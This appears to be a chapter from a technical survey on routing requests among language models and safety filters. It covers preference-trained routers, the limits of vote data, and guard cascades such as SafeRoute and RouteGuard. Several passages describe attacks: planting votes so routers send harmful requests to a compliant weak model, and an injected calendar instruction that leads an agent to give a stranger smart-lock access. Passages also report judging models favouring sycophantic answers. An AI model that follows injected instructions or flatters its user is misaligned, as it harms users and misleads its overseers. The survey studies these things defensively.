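The main tests paired a November 2023 version of GPT-4 with Mixtral 8x7B. Ong and colleagues used MT Bench, where another language model grades the answers, as well as 14,042 MMLU questions and more than 1,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They removed test questions that closely resembled a training request. The table gives the APGR of each predictor, first with the votes alone and then with added labels. The added labels came from the GPT-4 judge for MT Bench and GSM8K, and from exam questions for MMLU.

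| Predictor | MT Bench, votes | MT Bench, votes + judge | MMLU, votes | MMLU, votes + exam | GSM8K, votes | GSM8K, votes + judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.497 | 0.497 |
| Similarity-weighted ranking | 0.610 | 0.759 | 0.473 | 0.603 | 0.475 | 0.568 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.580 | 0.802 | 0.524 | 0.597 | 0.475 | 0.565 |
| BERT | 0.391 | 0.751 | 0.502 | 0.572 | 0.438 | 0.531 |
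| Llama 3 8B | 0.573 | 0.679 | 0.499 | 0.600 | 0.461 | 0.622 |

Routers trained only on votes helped little outside open conversation. On MMLU they performed about as well as the random baseline, and on GSM8K all four fell below it. On MT Bench three beat the baseline, while BERT did much worse than it. Ong and colleagues attribute the weak results of two of the predictors, which have far more parameters to fit than the other two, to a shortage of data.

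The added labels improved every predictor on every benchmark. On MT Bench, matrix factorisation without them had to send 74% of requests to GPT-4 to recover 80% of the gap, only slightly less than the 78% needed with random choice. With the judge's labels, it needed 31%. On MMLU, adding exam questions that made up only about 2% of the training data raised the best APGR from 0.524 to 0.603.

The gain on MT Bench probably overstates the method's benefit somewhat. A language model grades that benchmark, and the new training labels also came from a language model comparing the same two models, so the router may have learned partly to predict which answers such judges rate highly. On GSM8K, which has correct answers to check against, the judge's labels raised the APGR by 0.09 to 0.16, compared with 0.11 to 0.36 on MT Bench. The MMLU labels came from the same exam as the test, so that result shows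 the value of collecting a few labels on the requests an operator expects to receive, but it is weak evidence about unfamiliar kinds of requests.

The savings varied just as widely. Ong and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 costs $24.70 per million tokens and Mixtral $0.24. At those prices, the routers that recovered 80% of the gap with the fewest GPT-4 calls would cost about 68% less than GPT-4 alone on MT Bench, 36% less on GSM8K and 29% less on MMLU. The paper also reports savings of up to 3.66 times compared with choosing a model at random. To recover half of the gap on MT Bench, random choice must send 49% of requests to GPT-4, while the router must send 13.4%.

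Running the router adds little to the total cost. Similarity-weighted ranking was the most expensive of the four methods, at $39 per million requests, or roughly 0.4% of the cost of answering them with GPT-4. But it could handle only 2.9 requests a second, because it solves a new fitting problem for each one. Matrix factorisation handled 155 a second and cost $3.32 per million.

### Does the router recognise hard requests?

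Ong and colleagues tested the same trained routers on two pairs of models that were absent from the training data, changing only the models that received the requests. The pairs were Claude 3 Opus with Claude 3 Sonnet, and Llama 3.1 70B with Llama 3.1 8B. On MT Bench, matrix factorisation reached an APGR of 0.762 for the Claude pair and 0.738 for the Llama pair, not far below its 0.802 for the original pair. Similarity-weighted ranking did slightly better on the new pairs, at 0.772 and 0.767.

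The routers had evidently learned something about requests that holds for more than one pair of models, which is useful to an operator who replaces models often. But a router still predicts whether a 2023 strong model would beat a 2023 weak one, whichever models it now chooses between. If the new weak model is better at programming than the new strong one, the router's predictions will not reflect that. Ong and colleagues tested transfer only on MT Bench, the benchmark on which their routers did best.

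They suggest that the routers did best on MT Bench because its questions most resemble the training data. To measure this, they found the most similar training request for each test question and averaged the similarities. With votes alone, the average was 0.61 for MT Bench, 0.48 for MMLU and 0.49 for GSM8K, and it rose whenever they added labels.

Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025) found no such trend when they tested these routers in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* They assembled easy requests that a weak model should answer as well as a strong one, such as sums with a single operation, beginners' programming exercises and plain translations. Most of these were closer to the training data than MT Bench was. The matrix factorisation router still sent nearly all the easy requests to the strong model (a random router sent about half). It sent only 20% of MT Bench's writing questions there. It seems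 to have learned that strong models tend to win on mathematics and code, and so to send them every request on those topics, however easy.

These results all involve models from 2023 and 2024. In the main tests, the strong model cost about 100 times as much as the weak one, but the ratio is 25 in the September 2026 price list that Elbakoury and colleagues use. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what an operator would save today. The methods do not depend on those models, and later work has applied them to much larger collections of votes.

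### A leaderboard for every request

Frick and colleagues extended the idea from two classes of models to a pool of many individual models with Prompt-to-Leaderboard (P2L), which takes a request and outputs a Bradley-Terry score for each model. The probability that model i beats model j on request z is the logistic function of θ(z)ᵢ − θ(z)ⱼ, where θ(z) is the list of scores for that request. If the scores were the same for every request, P2L would be an ordinary leaderboard.

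Frick and colleagues build it from a language model that already follows instructions. They replace the layer that produces words with one that produces a score for each of 130 models, then train it on up to 1.5 million votes from Chatbot Arena. Suppose it scores model A 0.5 higher than model B on a request, which means it gives A a 62% chance of winning. If A wins the vote, training raises A's score and lowers B's by a small step proportional to 38%, the chance it gave B. If B wins, training lowers A's score and raises B's by a step proportional to 62%. Each vote compares only two models, but all the votes train the same underlying language model, so what it learns from one vote about SQL can improve its predictions for similar requests and other pairs of models.

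Frick and colleagues tested the predictions on 41,507 votes that they had kept out of training. P2L's improvement over the ordinary leaderboard was several times the leaderboard's improvement over giving every outcome the same probability. Knowing the request therefore improved the predictions far more than knowing which models are better on average.

#### Ties and pairs of bad answers

On Chatbot Arena, users can also vote for a tie or say that both answers are bad. The plain Bradley-Terry model doesn't account for these votes, but a router that considers cost needs them. In the invented example, if users pick a winner only when exactly one answer is right, the strong model wins 55% of the decided votes on both the list of dates and the contract clause. However, it raises the chance of success by 1 percentage point for the dates and 5 for the contract, because 90% of the votes on the dates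 are ties, compared with 51% on the contract.

Frick and colleagues add a number for each request that controls how likely a tie is. For bad answers, they imagine an extra model with a fixed score of zero and set

P(both bad) = 1 / (1 + e^(βA) + e^(βB)).

The chance that the voter rejects both answers is one in three if both models score 0 on a request, and about 6% if both score 2. A model's score therefore reflects how good its answers are, as well as how they compare with another model's.

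#### Choosing under a budget

The P2L router picks the model with the highest score when there is no budget. With a budget, it picks each model b with probability π(b). These probabilities maximise its average chance of beating an opponent from a given set while keeping the expected cost below a limit C. Frick and colleagues prove that they also give the router the highest possible Bradley-Terry score when it is ranked as another model on the leaderboard. The proof assumes that preferences are consistent with the Bradley-Terry model.

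Frick and colleagues' formulation applies the cost limit to each request separately. Suppose the weak model costs 1 cent, the strong one costs 10 and the limit is 5.5 cents. On any request where the strong model has the higher score, the router will use it with a probability of one half, regardless of how large its lead is. Dekoninck and colleagues' rule avoids this by applying the budget to the average over all requests. Frick and colleagues' router still benefits from identifying requests where the cheaper model is better. In a test with seven models and six budgets, it scored higher than single models of similar cost.

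#### Results on Chatbot Arena and beyond

Between 19 and 27 January 2025, Frick and colleagues entered four sizes of the router on Chatbot Arena, with no limit on cost, and collected 8,616 votes on the routers' answers. The routers chose among 34 models. All four routers scored higher than the best single model, an experimental version of Gemini that scored 1364. The best router scored 1389 and ranked first on the leaderboard.

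A lead of 25 points corresponds to winning about 54% of decided votes, and it is the best of four noisy results. The winning router had 1.5 billion parameters, and Frick and colleagues found no reason except chance for it to beat the 7-billion-parameter version. The more robust finding is that routers of every size beat the best single model. The advantage was larger when each router and model was judged on its worst category of request. There, the best router scored 51 points above the best single model, because a router can avoid sending a model the requests it handles badly. The 7-billion-parameter router sent much of the mathematics to OpenAI's o1 and much of the creative writing to Gemini.

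The voters in that test came from the same website as the training votes. LiveBench, a set of 1,000 questions with checkable answers, was a harder test of whether the preferences generalise. The largest P2L router scored 59.3, barely above the 59.2 scored by the best single model in hindsight, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other five sizes of P2L scored below Sonnet, between 54.9 and 58.4.

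However, an operator who had only the votes might not have picked Sonnet. ChatGPT-4o, which Frick and colleagues count among the top models on Chatbot Arena, scored 49.4 on LiveBench, ten points below the router. So predictions for individual requests seem to contain information about correctness that the overall ranking hides. An operator can use the same predictions to find a good fixed model. In tests on Chinese and mathematical requests, combining P2L's predictions for 100 to 250 requests nearly reproduced the leaderboard for the whole category, without any new votes.

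### Preference-trained routers in 2026

The highest-scoring recent router of this kind is Max, from Arena, the company that now runs Chatbot Arena. *Introducing Max* announced it in February 2026. Max is built on more than 5 million votes, over three times as many as P2L had, and also takes speed into account. Arena entered a version on its own leaderboard under a code name, and it reached first place with a score of 1500. In May 2026, *Multimodal Max* extended the router to images and other media. It reports that the router outranked every model in its pool in all supported categories except two kinds of image editing, where it came second.

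These are the company's own figures, from a leaderboard that it runs and that supplies the router's training votes. The lead may also have been brief. In the week of 5 to 11 October 2026, a version of Gemini 4 Argon was the top single model on the text leaderboard, with a score of 1525, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Scores from different months are not strictly comparable, and Arena updates Max from time to time. Still, a router of this type cannot estimate a new model's strengths until people have voted on that model's answers, so it is likely to be a little out of date after each release.

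*RouteJudge* (Lai, Hu and Ye, 2026) describes a public platform that tests routers by live votes. A user types a request and sets a budget, and 19 routers each pick a model. The two most-picked models then answer, and the user chooses between the answers without knowing which models wrote them. Every router that picked the winning model gets credit. A version of Ong and colleagues' matrix factorisation method led the ranking in June 2026 with an Elo score of 1278. Similarity-weighted ranking, which had been nearly as good in the original tests, came sixteenth with 1145.

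The ranking is based on only 109 votes, and Lai and colleagues call it an initial snapshot. A router is included in a comparison only if it chose one of the two finalist models, so some of the percentages could come from as few as 11 comparisons. The rule also gives no credit to a router that is the only one to choose the best model for a request, because that model does not answer the request.

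## What do preference data fail to tell a router?

Preference votes can show how two models compare on a request, which is enough to choose between them. But an operator also has to decide whether to pass a request to a human expert or check the answer with a safety filter, and those decisions depend on how good or harmful each answer is on its own. Comparisons don't show that, or how much is at stake. Both people and judging models also sometimes prefer the worse answer.

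### The missing absolute level

In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that one model beats another depends only on the difference between their scores, so adding the same number to both scores doesn't change that chance. Scores of 3.4 and 3 give the stronger model a 60% chance of winning, and so do scores of −2.6 and −3. The first pair might belong to two sound explanations of a tax rule, and the second to two explanations so wrong that following either would get the reader fined.

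When a router scores models separately for each request, adding 5 to every model's score on one request, without changing the scores on any other, leaves all the predicted win probabilities the same. A model that scores 3 on one request and 1 on another may therefore be doing better on the second.

Two requests can produce the same split of votes but need different routing. In the invented request to find a fault in a program, the strong model succeeds 90% of the time and the weak one 50%, which gives the strong model 45% of the votes and the weak one 5%, with the rest ties. If users vote by the same rule on a harder request, where the models succeed 50% and 10% of the time, the votes split the same way. The strong model nets 80 cents on the first request, more than the 70 cents from a human expert who always succeeds and costs 30 cents. On the harder request it nets only 40 cents, so the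 router should send that request to the expert.

The two cases differ in why the answers tie. In the first, both answers are right 45% of the time and both are wrong 5% of the time. In the second, these figures are reversed.

### What a "both are bad" vote adds

A separate "both are bad" button can distinguish these cases. If users press it whenever both answers are wrong, it gets 5% of the votes in the first case and 45% in the second. Frick and colleagues' extended model takes these votes into account, which is why the level of a score has a meaning in that model.

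Merging "both are bad" votes with ordinary ties loses the information that some voters rejected both answers. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024. "Both are bad" received 17.0% of them and "tie" 18.7%, so nearly half the votes in a merged category would come from people who had rejected both answers.

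An ordinary tie is also informative, though mostly about the request. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 score 3,000 requests for difficulty and subjectivity from 0 to 5. Ties were 37% more likely on requests scored 0 for difficulty and 35% more likely on those scored 0 for subjectivity. The gap between the two models' overall ratings made almost no difference to the chance of a tie. Leaving the models' ratings unchanged after ties improved predictions of later votes by 0.5–3%, depending on the rating system.

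For a router, a tie often means the cheaper model is good enough. Counting "both are bad" as a tie mixes requests that either model can handle with requests that neither can.

"Both are bad" votes are hard to interpret because voters' standards change. Chen and colleagues followed pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed, and found that the share of these votes on the same pair rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Individual voters, tracked by network address, also became harsher. The data cannot show whether people wanted better answers or had become quicker to notice flaws. The stronger model's share of the decided votes, however, showed no trend in 2024.

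A router trained on several years of votes would therefore mix different standards of acceptability. Chen and colleagues removed most of the drift by measuring it on other pairs of unchanged models, which cut the average rise for 18 frequently judged models from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. They also suggest asking voters separately which answer is better and whether each is acceptable.

Even if voters always applied the same standard, their votes would measure only what satisfies them. Someone who doesn't know the right dose of a medicine may accept a wrong one, and someone who wants help with a crime may be satisfied with a harmful answer.

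### The missing stakes

Suppose the strong model has a 0.6 probability of winning on each of two requests. One asks for a birthday message, and the two models' answers differ in tone. The other asks how much of a medicine to give a child, and the answers differ in the dose. Whatever threshold a router sets on win probability, it will send both requests to the same model. With a threshold of 0.55, both go to the strong model, and with a threshold of 0.65, both go to the weak one.

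To separate them, the operator needs to know how much more the better answer is worth than the worse one. Call this amount s, and let p be the probability that the strong model gives the better answer. Ignoring ties, the expected gain from using the strong model is

ps − (1 − p)s = (2p − 1)s.

With p at 0.6, the gain is one fifth of s. If the better birthday message is worth 5 cents more, the strong model adds 1 cent of value, which does not cover its extra cost of 9 cents. If the wrong dose does 500 cents' worth of damage, the strong model adds 100 cents. The strong model is worth using when

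p > 1/2 + d/(2s),

where d is its extra cost. For the medicine the threshold is 0.509. For the birthday message it is 1.4, so no probability would be high enough. An operator who sets the threshold at 0.6 for everything is in effect assuming that the better answer is always worth 45 cents more than the other.

The stakes can also vary between answers to the same request. Suppose the weak model has a warmer manner and wins 90% of the votes on questions about medicines, and each win is worth 5 cents. In the other 10% it gets the dose wrong, which costs 500 cents. A router trained on the votes would pick the weak model nearly every time, even though it loses an average of 45.5 cents a request compared with the strong model, before counting the difference in price.

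An operator could handle the most serious cases with a rule for certain subjects. A more general remedy is to have experts score answers in points, with large penalties for dangerous mistakes. The difference between two scores then shows how much the choice matters.

### What voters and judging models reward

Votes reflect how an answer is presented as well as what it says. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's website for comparing models, warns that people may favour answers that are longer, more confident or more conversational, or that contain more emojis, even when the information is no better. A fast reply may also seem more reliable than a slow one. These effects are hard to remove from the data because some users do want a friendlier or more detailed answer.

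Votes also don't clearly show which feature of an answer people are responding to. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of about 137,000 decided votes from the same French site, notes that longer answers tend to have more lists and bold text. It also cautions that rankings based on such votes do not directly measure factual accuracy.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) estimates how citations affect the win rate of answers to research questions, controlling for length and content. More varied citations raised an answer's win rate by 11.7%, while more citations in total lowered it by 6.5%. Mismatches between the citations in the text and the reference list lowered it by 10.1%. So voters penalise some visible carelessness, but checking whether the sources support the claims takes them much longer than noticing that a reference list is varied.

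A router that learns to predict votes will choose models for whatever qualities win votes. An operator might then send requests to an expensive model largely because people like its layout, when the cheap model could have produced the same layout if instructed to.

Language models acting as judges have different biases from people. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared the preferences of the two, using pairs of answers in which one had been altered to display a particular flaw. The models favoured sycophantic answers, which flatter or agree with the user, about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

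Models used as judges also rarely call a tie. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 judged pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and called a tie on only 4.25% of single-turn requests, including cases where both answers were poor. People chose one of the two tie buttons in about 36% of the votes that Chen and colleagues studied, although those votes were on a different set of requests. Training a router on such a judge's verdicts would give it few examples of requests that are very easy or too hard for both models.

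Many of these forced verdicts mean little. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to score answers separately on a ten-point scale and also to pick the better of two. The separate scores differed by an average of only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, yet both still picked winners. On many questions with almost no gap, they often changed their verdict when asked again. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that irrelevant features, such as an assertive tone, reversed a judging model's preference more often when it compared answers directly than when it scored them separately.

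### Correcting votes with a few expert scores

Expert scores can supply what votes lack, but they are scarce. The Meta-Router method by Zhang and colleagues uses a small number of them to correct a much larger set of preference labels. Each expert score records how many points better the expensive model's answer is than the cheap one's. Each preference label is 1 if the expensive model wins, 0 for a tie and −1 if it loses. The researchers first rescale the expert scores to vary about as much as the preference labels, which they found improved the results substantially.

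For a request q, let m(q) be the average gain according to experts and η(q) the average gain according to preferences. The bias of the preference labels is

Δ(q) = m(q) − η(q),

and it can differ from one kind of request to another. Crowds might overrate the expensive model on diet questions, for example, and underrate it on questions about test results.

The bias is hard to estimate because each request has only one of the two kinds of label. Zhang and colleagues treat this like a medical study in which each patient receives one of two treatments. The request corresponds to the patient and the grading method to the treatment, so the bias corresponds to the treatment's effect on that kind of patient. Statisticians already have methods for estimating such effects.

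The approach assumes that expert scores define true quality and that random errors in both kinds of label average out to zero. It also requires the two sets of requests to overlap, meaning that any kind of request has some chance of receiving either kind of label. If all the expert scores concern exam questions and all the votes concern poems, the data can't show how biased the votes on poems are. Zhang and colleagues propose discarding preference labels outside the area of overlap, but leave the details to future work.

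The version that did best in their tests, the *R-learner*, works as follows.

1. Combine the two sets, with a marker t that equals 1 for an expert score and 0 for a preference label.
2. Train one predictor for the average label γ(q), ignoring its kind, and another for p(q), the probability that a request like q has an expert score.
3. Subtract these predictions from the label and from the marker.
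4. Find the function Δ(q) for which (t − p(q))Δ(q) best matches what is left of the labels.
5. Add the estimated Δ(q) to every preference label, combine the corrected labels with the expert scores, and train a final predictor of m(q).

Step 4 works because the average label on requests like q is η(q) + p(q)Δ(q). Expert scores differ from this by (1 − p(q))Δ(q) on average, and preference labels by −p(q)Δ(q), so dividing the difference by 1 − p(q) or −p(q) respectively gives the bias, Δ(q). Suppose one label in ten on diet questions is an expert score, and the expensive model's average gain is 0.1 according to experts and 0.5 according to preferences. The overall average is 0.46. Expert scores are on average 0.36 below it, and dividing −0.36 by 0.9 gives a bias of −0.4. Preference labels are on average 0.04 above it, and dividing 0.04 by −0.1 also gives −0.4.

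If the expensive model's extra cost equals 0.2 units of quality, a router would send diet questions to the expensive model based on the raw preference labels, but to the cheap model based on the corrected ones.

A second version, the *DR-learner*, trains a separate predictor for each kind of label and uses p(q) to correct their errors. With enough data, it estimates the bias correctly if either p(q) or the two predictors are accurate. Both versions should help most when the bias follows a simpler pattern than the quality gain, because a few hundred expert scores may be enough to learn the bias but not the gain.

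#### The test on health questions

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, for which 262 physicians helped write detailed scoring rules. The expensive model was Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheap one Gemma 3 12B. In each of 100 rounds, the researchers set aside 500 conversations for testing and used 100, 500 or 1,000 others with expert-type scores. The remaining 3,500 to 4,400 conversations had only preference labels.

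The paper compared the two versions of Meta-Router with a router trained only on the expert-type scores and another trained on all the labels without distinguishing their kinds. It measured how much each router improved quality over random choice when both used the expensive model equally often. Meta-Router gave the best results, particularly when expert-type scores were scarce. The router trained on the mixed labels barely beat random choice, even with a relatively large number of expert-type scores. The paper shows the gains as curves and gives no summary numbers.

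Ong and colleagues got a large improvement from adding exam questions to their votes because those questions covered a subject about which the votes contained little information. In the HealthBench test, both kinds of label covered the same kinds of request, and the biased ones outnumbered the others by at least 3.5 to 1, so the two results need not conflict.

GPT-5-mini produced both kinds of label in the experiment, with no human votes or new expert scores. It was given the physicians' scoring rules for one kind, and only the question and the two answers for the other. The test therefore shows that the method can correct a judging model that lacks the scoring rules, which is a narrower problem than correcting the tastes of a crowd. The researchers also split the conversations at random, so both sets covered the same kinds of conversation. An operator who combines public votes with a hospital's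 own scores would have no guarantee of that.

### Topic instead of difficulty

The easy requests that the matrix factorisation router sent to the strong model come from a benchmark of 3,087 requests by Kassem and colleagues. The benchmark covers coding, maths, translation, factual questions and general instructions, as well as requests that contain personal data or ask for harmful help. The assumption that a weak model can handle the easy requests is safe for one-step sums, but perhaps less safe for the programming problems from LeetCode, a site for practising coding interviews.

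The researchers tested three of Ong and colleagues' routers and two commercial routers from Amazon, one that chooses between two Llama models and one that chooses between two Claude models. The table shows the percentage of requests each router sent to its stronger model.

| Router | Simple code | Easy LeetCode | Simple maths | Translation | Writing | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
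| Matrix factorisation | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 4 |
| BERT | 100 | 100 | 98 | 94 | 45 | 8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 92 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 55 | 48 |
| Random choice | 57 | 51 | 50 | 49 | 55 | 50 |
| Amazon, Llama models | 32 | 24 | 70 | 65 | 75 | 69 |
| Amazon, Claude models | 30 | 7 | 64 | 80 | 70 | 10 |

The BERT and Llama 3 8B routers sent about as many simple code, maths and translation requests to the strong model as the matrix factorisation router did. Simple factual questions were an exception for the matrix factorisation router. The commercial routers sent their stronger models far fewer coding requests but still sent them most of the simple sums.

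Two further experiments point to topic as the cause. Kassem and colleagues added words related to maths or coding to requests about other subjects that had gone to the weak model, and on average 98% of these requests then went to the strong model. When they raised the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8, the share of MT Bench's maths questions sent to the strong model fell from 100% to zero, so the router must have given all those questions fairly similar win probabilities. Changing the threshold is therefore a poor remedy, because it moves easy and hard maths questions together and also affects other topics.

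The results for harmful requests are more worrying. Two of the three preference-trained routers sent over 90% of them to the weak model, Mistral 7B. Mistral complied with every harmful request in the tests, while GPT-4o refused the plainly worded ones. The third router did about the same as random choice. There were only 50 harmful requests, but the first two routers' results are too far from 50% to be chance.

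Kassem and colleagues suspect the training data, because 45 of the 48 harmful requests that the matrix factorisation router sent to the weak model closely resembled requests in those data. They say someone could plant votes to steer such requests towards a vulnerable model. Ordinary votes are also a plausible cause, because a person who wants a harmful answer will probably vote for a model that gives it over one that refuses. Sending such requests to the weak model does no harm if that model is just as safe, so the 10% for the Claude router is not in itself evidence of a problem.

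### Which labels to collect

Most everyday requests have no answer key. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a training set limited to questions with clear answers may not represent what people usually ask. When a response is meant to please the reader, as a birthday message is, a preference is close to a direct measure of quality. Voters became harsher during 2024, but their choices between two answers stayed steady. The LiveBench results for Frick and colleagues' router suggest that votes also contain some information about correctness.

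Votes are the better label for writing, conversation and other matters of taste, where a poor answer does little damage. If the operator can also call on a human expert, voters should say whether each answer is acceptable, and the operator should record the date of each vote.

An answer key is better than preference votes for sums, code with tests and questions with known answers. Its results don't depend on how appealing a response is, it costs little to apply, and it shows when both models have failed. Expert scores are worth paying for when a request has no answer key and a mistake could be serious, as in medicine or law. Votes can supplement a small set of scores if both cover the same kinds of request.

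A judging model is useful when the operator needs more labels than people can provide. It should normally score each answer separately against written rules, because its direct comparisons between answers are less stable. The operator should also check a sample of its scores against experts' scores.

Operators need to label harm separately, whether they use votes, answer keys or quality scores. A dangerous answer can be correct, well written and exactly what the user wanted, and it would then do well on all three.

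## How is a safeguard chosen for each request?

A service can use requests and answers labeled as harmful or harmless to learn both which filter, if any, should inspect a request and what to do when a request looks risky. It might block the request, answer it under extra safety instructions, ask a human, or hand it to another model, as some commercial services do.

Choosing a filter is much like choosing a model, except that harmful requests are usually rare. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a filter that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests will block about ten harmless requests for every harmful one it receives. The choice of filter therefore affects ordinary users far more often than it affects people with bad intentions.

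### When a small filter is enough

*SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) starts with two versions of the guard model Llama-Guard-3, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. In one example, a user asks how to dispose of a body in the video game *Hitman* and gets an answer about the game. The small guard labels the exchange harmful, and the large one correctly labels it safe.

Such cases are uncommon. Lee and colleagues compared the guards on WildGuardMix, a collection of labeled prompts and answers, using the F1 score,

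F1 = 2T / (2T + E),

where T is the number of harmful cases the guard catches and E is its total number of errors, counting both misses and false alarms. The small guard scored 0.670 and the large one 0.705. An oracle that used the large guard only where the small one was wrong and the large one right would score 0.810, and would use the large guard's verdict on just 5.1% of cases. It beats the large guard because the small one is sometimes right where the large one is wrong.

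SafeRoute is trained to find that 5%. The training label is 1 if the small guard is wrong and the large one is right, and 0 otherwise. This includes cases where both are wrong, because using the large guard wouldn't help. The label is the same for missed threats and false alarms, so an operator more concerned about missed threats would have to give them extra weight in training.

Few training cases have the label 1, so Lee and colleagues had a language model write seven paraphrases of each case, and gave the router roughly equal numbers of cases with each label in every batch.

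The router's input is the list of numbers that the small guard computes at the last token, just before giving its verdict. The small guard therefore has to run on every request, which makes SafeRoute a cascade, although Lee and colleagues call it a router. When they instead used a general-purpose text model to represent the request, the router overfitted severely: it learned the training cases and did badly on new ones.

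A simpler rule is to call the large guard whenever the small one is uncertain. Lee and colleagues measured uncertainty by entropy and called the large guard when it exceeded 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of harm between about 11% and 89%. They also tried correcting the small guard's probabilities with three standard methods before applying the rule. The table shows each rule's average F1 score over six benchmarks for finding the cases labeled 1.

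| Rule for calling the large guard | Large guard: Llama-Guard-3-8B | Large guard: Granite-Guardian-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.347 | 0.365 |
| Uncertainty, temperature scaling | 0.166 | 0.198 |
| Uncertainty, contextual calibration | 0.295 | 0.321 |
| Uncertainty, batch calibration | 0.202 | 0.242 |
| SafeRoute | 0.496 | 0.527 |

The small guard's uncertainty is a poor guide to when to call the large guard, because the large guard may be just as likely to get the case wrong. Relying on uncertainty also misses cases where the small guard is confident but wrong. SafeRoute is far from perfect too. A router would score 0.5 if half its calls to the large guard were useful and it missed half the cases that needed one. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, routing by uncertainty alone did better than SafeRoute with both large guards.

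Even so, SafeRoute detected harm about as well as Llama-Guard-3-8B alone, and added less delay than any of the uncertainty rules. With Granite as the large guard, some uncertainty rules detected slightly more harm than SafeRoute on two of the six benchmarks, but they added more delay.

Lee and colleagues also prove a limit on what bad choices can cost:

average loss ≤ oracle's average loss + M√P(wrong choice).

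Here the loss is a penalty for assigning a low probability to the correct label, and M measures how much the two guards' losses typically differ. If the router chooses the wrong guard in 4% of cases, the extra loss is at most 0.2M. Reducing the error rate to 1% would halve that limit. But the error rate depends on how well the router's training data represent the requests it will receive, and the router has no direct information about what the large guard has learned. Giving the router the large guard's internal state improved its accuracy but made the system slower than using the large guard for every request.

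### Sending requests to specialised filters

Filters can also cover different subjects. RouteGuard, built by Mo and colleagues, has five small expert filters, for agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks such as hate speech. Each has 0.6 billion parameters and checks only for violations in its own field. The router is also a guard model, fine-tuned to output a list of the experts, if any, that should inspect a conversation.

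One conversation in the data shows why several experts may be needed. A user asks an agent to look up a doctor's appointment. The calendar entry contains a planted instruction to give a stranger permanent access to the user's smart lock, and the agent follows it. The correct labels are agent safety, cyberattack and non-violent unethical behaviour, which belong to three different experts. RouteGuard reports every violation found by any expert it calls, even if the other experts don't flag it.

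Mo and colleagues assembled GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 conversations from nine existing datasets, to train and test the system. About half of the conversations are unsafe. These span 15 categories, and 35% of them fall into more than one. Three language models from different companies labeled every conversation. The models' label was kept for the 20,133 conversations on which all three agreed, and human annotators decided the other 12,327. Models therefore supplied 62% of the labels, although Mo and colleagues call the benchmark human-annotated.

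They held out all data from two of the nine sources to test the filters on unfamiliar data. The table compares RouteGuard with single filters that they fine-tuned on the same training data. Accuracy is the share of conversations correctly classified as safe or unsafe, and category F1 measures how well the violations in unsafe conversations are identified. All figures are percentages.

| System | Accuracy, familiar sources | Accuracy, held-out sources | F1 for unsafe, held-out | Category F1, held-out |
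|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouteGuard, 4B router | 89.21 | 86.76 | 66.05 | 53.08 |
| RouteGuard, 8B router | 89.19 | 87.09 | 66.33 | 53.00 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 89.17 | 83.13 | 46.43 | 34.59 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 88.20 | 84.77 | 66.11 | 46.38 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 88.58 | 83.88 | 65.64 | 44.25 |

On familiar sources, RouteGuard is about as accurate as the best single filter (89.21% against 89.17%). On held-out sources, its lead is larger (87.09% against 84.77%), and it is clearly better at naming the violation.

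RouteGuard with the 8B router is more accurate than Llama Guard on the held-out sources but catches fewer unsafe conversations. Across the 6,663 conversations in those sources, RouteGuard made about 860 errors and Llama Guard about 1,015. Putting these counts into the formula for F1 shows that RouteGuard caught about 850 unsafe conversations and Llama Guard about 990. RouteGuard therefore missed about 140 more unsafe conversations but raised about 300 fewer false alarms. This tradeoff would suit an operator worried about needless refusals but might not suit one guarding against serious harm.

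Specialisation helps most in fields that differ from ordinary moderation. The small agent-safety expert scored 94% on naming violations in its field, compared with 83% for a general filter more than ten times its size. For non-violent misconduct, a general filter of the same size did slightly better than the expert. Making the experts larger helped little.

The router matters at least as much as the experts. With the same five experts but a nearest-neighbour router, accuracy on familiar sources fell to 71%. RouteGuard does not save money, because a 4B router alone costs as much to run as a 4B filter. Its practical advantage is that an operator can add an expert for a new threat without retraining the old ones. The router does need retraining, for which Mo and colleagues used 20% of the data from all fields.

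#### When the router calls no filter

If the router returns an empty list, RouteGuard labels the conversation safe without sending it to any expert, so nothing later in the system can correct a wrong empty list. If the router wrongly clears 5% of unsafe conversations and the experts catch 95% of the rest, the system catches about 90% of unsafe conversations. Even perfect experts could not raise that above 95%.

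Calling the wrong expert can also cause a missed violation, because each expert is trained to report nothing when the violation lies outside its field. Mo and colleagues do not report how many of RouteGuard's misses come from empty lists, from wrong experts, or from the right expert failing to detect the violation. An operator would want this breakdown because each cause needs a different fix.

Checking a random sample of the cleared requests is unlikely to reveal much. If 50 in every million cleared requests are harmful, a sample of 10,000 will contain 0.5 harmful requests on average. The operator would learn more by running a large set of known harmful requests through the router and counting how many it clears. The operator can also require high confidence before skipping the experts, or run a lightweight general filter on every request.

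### A cheap screen before a stronger filter

In a cascade, or staged system, a first filter that uses little compute passes anything suspicious to a stronger second filter. An operator can set up the cascade so that only the second filter can block anything. Many false alarms from the first filter are then acceptable, because each one leads only to a second inspection.

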